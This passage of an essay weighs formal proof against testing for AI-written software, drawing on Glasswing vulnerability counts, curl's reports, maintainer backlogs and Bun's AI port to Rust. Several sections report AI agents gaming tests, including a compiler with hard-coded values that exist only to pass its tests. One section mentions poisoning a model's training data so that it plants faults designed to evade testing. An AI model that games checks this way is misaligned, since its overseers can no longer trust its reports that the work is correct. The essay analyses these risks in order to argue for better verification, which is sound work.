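| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the "confirmed as real" category includes duplicates and faults that the maintainers don't intend to fix. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck went through the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger and found 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). He counted only 217 public fixes, compared with Anthropic's 629, presumably because Anthropic's total includes some that it has not yet listed individually.

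In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) complained in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic now publishes cryptographic fingerprints of many findings in advance, so outsiders can later check that it hasn't changed the descriptions. This prevents some kinds of cheating but doesn't show how many of the unreviewed candidates are real.

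The results for curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, are much worse than the averages. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, first received reports of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities and rejected four, according to etn.se's *Enklare AI-verktyg hittar samma buggar som Mythos*. By November he had received 45 reports and analysed 34. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity.

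But curl had unusually few bugs left to find, because its developers had already used other AI tools to find and fix two or three hundred. Suppose a scanner finds 90 percent of the real faults in any project and also raises ten false alarms. If the project has 100 faults, 90 of the scanner's 100 reports are right, but if it has only five, about 70 percent of the reports are wrong. A high share of false reports can therefore mean that earlier searches removed most of the faults. Stenberg thinks the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, but he considers AI tools far better than older code analysers.

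### Finding faults faster than people can fix them

Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of reported vulnerabilities rose by about 650 a month and the number of fixes by about 100. The number of unfixed reports grew from about 1,500 to about 4,460. At about 100 fixes a month, maintainers would need nearly four years to deal with them even if no more arrived. The backlog overstates the danger, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check and some of those will be wrong. Others are minor, or arrived too recently for anyone to have fixed them.

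Still, the shortage of people is real. Anthropic found that a serious vulnerability took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Messages to the security inbox of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, rose from about nine a month to roughly 70, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Companies with paid staff cope better. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Microsoft released more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, compared with about 1,200 in all of 2025. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* argues that finding and disclosing vulnerabilities probably won't secure open-source software unless someone also looks after the projects' ability to respond.

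So far attackers have exploited few of the known vulnerabilities. The public register gained about 95,000 entries in 2026, and according to Hackaday only around 200 of them, or about one in 475, were on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities. The list leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, and more attackers will get capable models as prices fall. But anyone who claims that cheap searching for vulnerabilities has already made unproved software intolerable has to explain why so few of them are known to have been exploited.

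Proof could relieve some of the pressure on maintainers. About two thirds of the Glasswing findings with published entries in the register are memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer. A proof like those by Anthropic and Theorem would rule out all such errors in the code it covers, whereas a patch removes only one. A maintainer could then reject a report of a memory error in that code, or treat it as a sign that one of the proof's assumptions is wrong. The remaining third includes missing permission checks and faulty certificate verification. Proving that a program never crashes does not rule those out, and somebody would have to specify who is allowed to do what before a proof could.

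### The argument for proving what AI writes

AI also changes who writes the software. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that AI will make formal verification common. For most systems, he writes, the expected cost of faults has been lower than the cost of the proofs that would eliminate them, partly because users bear the cost of the faults. He says AI makes proofs both cheaper and more necessary, because people would otherwise have to review everything the AI writes. Kleppmann would rather have the AI prove its code correct, and would then prefer that code to handwritten code. Like Tegmark and Omohundro, he relies on the checker to reject any invalid proof the AI produces.

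He expects writing the specification to become the difficult part, though he thinks this is much easier than writing a proof by hand. He suggests that people might eventually stop looking at AI-written code, just as they don't look at the machine code a compiler produces.

The comparison with compilers supports proof less than it seems to. Programmers stopped reading machine code long before anyone had proved a compiler correct, and Csmith later found faults in every compiler it tested. Programmers trusted compilers because they had long experience with them and millions of other people used the same ones. AI-written code could likewise become acceptable without proof once it had a good enough record. It doesn't have one yet, and a new program written for one customer will never have millions of users to expose its faults.

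Leo de Moura, who leads the development of Lean, made the argument more urgently in February 2026, in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*. Google and Microsoft were reporting that AI wrote 25 to 30 percent of their new code. De Moura thinks that people stop reviewing AI-written code carefully when it is usually good enough, and that engineers then lose track of what their systems do. An attacker who tampered with a model's training data might also get the model to put subtle faults designed to evade testing into many programs at once.

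De Moura also objects to relying on tests because an AI system that can see them may write code that passes them without solving the problem. A function meant to recognise prime numbers can pass ten tests by storing ten answers. He cites a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's AI agents wrote in two weeks for less than $20,000. It could compile Linux, but he reports that it contained values put there only to satisfy its tests.

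De Moura's other main example, Heartbleed, supports a broader conclusion than the one he draws. This fault in OpenSSL exposed the private data of millions of people and went unnoticed through two years of human review. A person wrote it, so it is a reason to prove OpenSSL correct whether a person or an AI writes the code. De Moura also has an obvious interest in the success of Lean, but his point about tests holds anyway, because it concerns how far to trust a test result when the programmer has been trained to pass tests.

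### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In July 2026 its developers used AI to port it from the programming language Zig to Rust. The port covered 535,496 lines and took 11 days, and the developers accepted it because it passed the tests.

At 200 lines an hour, a careful reviewer would need about 2,700 hours to read that much code, which is 11 working days for thirty people doing nothing else. The argument from present practice assumes that people write and review the software. That assumption no longer holds for a program like this one, so the record of human-written, human-reviewed software can't simply be applied to it.

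Tests are better evidence for a port than for a new program, though, because developers can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and check that the results match. Rust's compiler also rejects most memory errors, except in sections that the programmer has marked as unsafe. In effect it proves a modest theorem about the rest of the code, much like the type-checking that Hoare described. But faults in the compiler can leave gaps in this guarantee. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic's researchers reported several dozen such faults in December, including one that let ordinary "safe" code use memory that the program had already released.

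The tests can't show that the port preserves behaviour that nobody tested, which is where an attacker would look. A proof that the two versions are equivalent would in principle cover that behaviour too, but writing it by hand at seL4's rate would take about 1,200 person-years. AI has made proofs faster to write, but not yet fast enough to make one practical for half a million lines of varied code. Developers can usually restart a tool that crashes, so it may well have been sensible to accept Bun because it passed its tests, but that is a poor precedent for software whose failure can kill someone.

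### Do AI programmers make more faults?

There is little good evidence on this. Engineers at Amazon Web Services and the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO compared AI-written functions with production code in *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026). They gave several AI models the requirements and surrounding context for 822 functions that AUMOVIO's engineers had written, and had the models write the functions again. Automatic checkers then counted violations of rules based on automotive coding standards. The table gives the average number of violations per function, with the best AI result in each column.

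| | C, coding rules | C, architecture rules | C++, coding rules | C++, architecture rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human production code | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Best AI result | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.25 | 0.02 |

The AI seems much better than the engineers at writing C, as measured by checkers that only look for patterns in the text. For example, they check whether a function that receives a pointer tests that it points to something. AI models add such tests everywhere, while an engineer leaves one out if another part of the program already makes it unnecessary. The extra tests take up memory and make the program's timing harder to analyse, and they don't necessarily make the program safer. Nobody compiled or ran the generated functions for this comparison, so it can't show which code had fewer faults.

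The engineers who used the assistant for two weeks were cautious about it. Of the nine, one thought its code always followed the rules and five thought it did most of the time. When asked which of the assistant's three tools they used most, they chose the check-only tool slightly more often than either of the others. They also ran that tool on their own work.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI-written code could pass formal checks. They had an AI model write Java controllers for three robots, including an underwater vehicle that has to avoid collisions. None of 30 runs passed when the model had only one attempt, but all 15 passed when it could try again using error reports from the verification tools. Telling the model only whether its code compiled was not enough, so the improvement came from the verification tools and not just from extra attempts.

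This doesn't show that people do better, since the experts who wrote seL4 didn't produce provable code at the first attempt either. The controllers were also small, at about 220 to 618 lines, and the tools checked models extracted from the Java, so the results apply to the Java only if the extraction was correct. The result does suggest a practical use for proof, because an AI system can respond to a failed proof at once and as often as necessary, whereas a failed proof used to mean weeks of work for a specialist.

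De Moura cites a finding that nearly half of AI-generated code fails basic security tests, but he gives no figure for human-written code. This evidence isn't enough to tell with confidence whether AI or human programmers make more faults per line, and the answer probably changes with each new model.

### AI as reviewer and tester

People who are happy with testing can reply that AI also improves testing and review. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues describe an AI agent that reads a program, works out general properties its results should have, and tests them on many generated inputs. The agent found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, three of the most widely used Python packages.

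Anthropic's December test on 21 known logic errors gives a better idea of what such methods miss, because it compared informal correctness arguments with three other methods. A logic error makes a program break one of its own rules, often without crashing. Nine of the errors came from the database SQLite and the rest from three libraries for images and compression. Claude Mythos 5 ran each method three times per error. It could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run and succeeded if any input made the faulty version behave differently from the repaired one.

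| Method | Found without being told the rule | Found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an AI agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal arguments that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with AI help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution directed by AI | 0 | 13 by reading the code, of which the tool confirmed 2 |

Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of actual values and uses a solver to find inputs that would lead to a particular result. Like fuzzing, it needs a way to recognise a wrong answer, and here only the rule provided one. Even with the rule, fuzzing found only one error, presumably because the inputs that break such rules are hard to hit by chance. Years of fuzzing without finding a bug are therefore decent evidence against crashes but very weak evidence against logic errors.

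Successive models quickly got better at code review. Without the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 errors, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. The models found some of these errors from memory, but on the nine that no model recognised, they found none, one and five respectively. That is still a large improvement, and it also helps attackers.

Whether better review is enough depends on how much code there is to review. Suppose a team writes 1,000 lines a week containing ten faults, and its reviewers catch six, so four reach users. With AI, the team writes 10,000 lines a week. Even if the AI makes only half as many faults per line, that is 50 faults. If the reviewers still have time for only 1,000 lines, they catch three of the five faults in those lines, and 47 reach users. An AI reviewer that reads everything and catches 70 percent, about the share that Mythos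 5.2 found, would let 15 through. To get back to four, it would have to catch 92 percent.

The software in this example now has 1.5 faults per thousand lines, down from four. If the extra code goes into other useful programs that can fail harmlessly, users are probably better off. If it all goes into one critical product, an attacker, who needs only one fault, has nearly four times as many to find as before.

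The example also assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the programmer's. Zinovyeva and colleagues warn that if the same family of models writes the code and checks it, both may miss the same defect. The worry is reasonable, because the AI-written versions of Knight and Leveson's missile program failed together far more often than chance would predict. A proof checker avoids this problem because it doesn't share the model's error patterns, but only for the properties in the specification. If the same model also wrote the specification, the specification may contain the same mistake as the code, and the proof checker would miss it.

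### Should the author of the code matter?

When an AI model writes a brake controller, the result is ordinary code that people can read, test and prove correct like any other program. This differs from an AI component that drives a car, which is a neural network, because nobody can specify everything the network should recognise. There is no technical reason to hold the AI-written controller to a different standard of proof from one that a person wrote.

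A rule based on authorship would also be hard to apply. Most programs will soon contain code from both people and AI, often in the same function, and a supplier could avoid the stricter rule by having an employee retype or lightly edit the AI's work. The evidence required for a program should depend on what happens if it fails and on who can send it inputs.

Some kinds of evidence are worth less when an AI wrote the code. Hoare argued that when a program passes severe tests at the first attempt, we can infer something about its programmers. That inference is much weaker if the programmer is a model that has seen the tests or has learned to satisfy tests in general. Developers can restore some of its strength by withholding a set of tests from the model.

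Past success is also weaker evidence for AI-written code. Strigini and Povyakalo would count earlier fault-free products of the same process, but a company that moves to a new AI model every few months changes its process each time and may never build up enough comparable products with a long enough history. A proof doesn't depend on that history, so it is relatively more valuable for AI-written code, even though the standard stays the same.

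Another risk is that engineers stop understanding the software they run. In the DynamoDB outage, engineers who understood the system repaired it by hand. If nobody had read the code, as Kleppmann imagines, they would have had to learn how it worked during the outage or rely on an AI model to explain it. A formal specification helps because it records what the system is supposed to do, but engineers still need to learn how to repair the system. For critical software, a regulator could reasonably require that named people can explain how each component works and have practised recovering from its failure.

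That requirement would also apply to human-written code, and many old systems would fail it because the people who understood them have retired.
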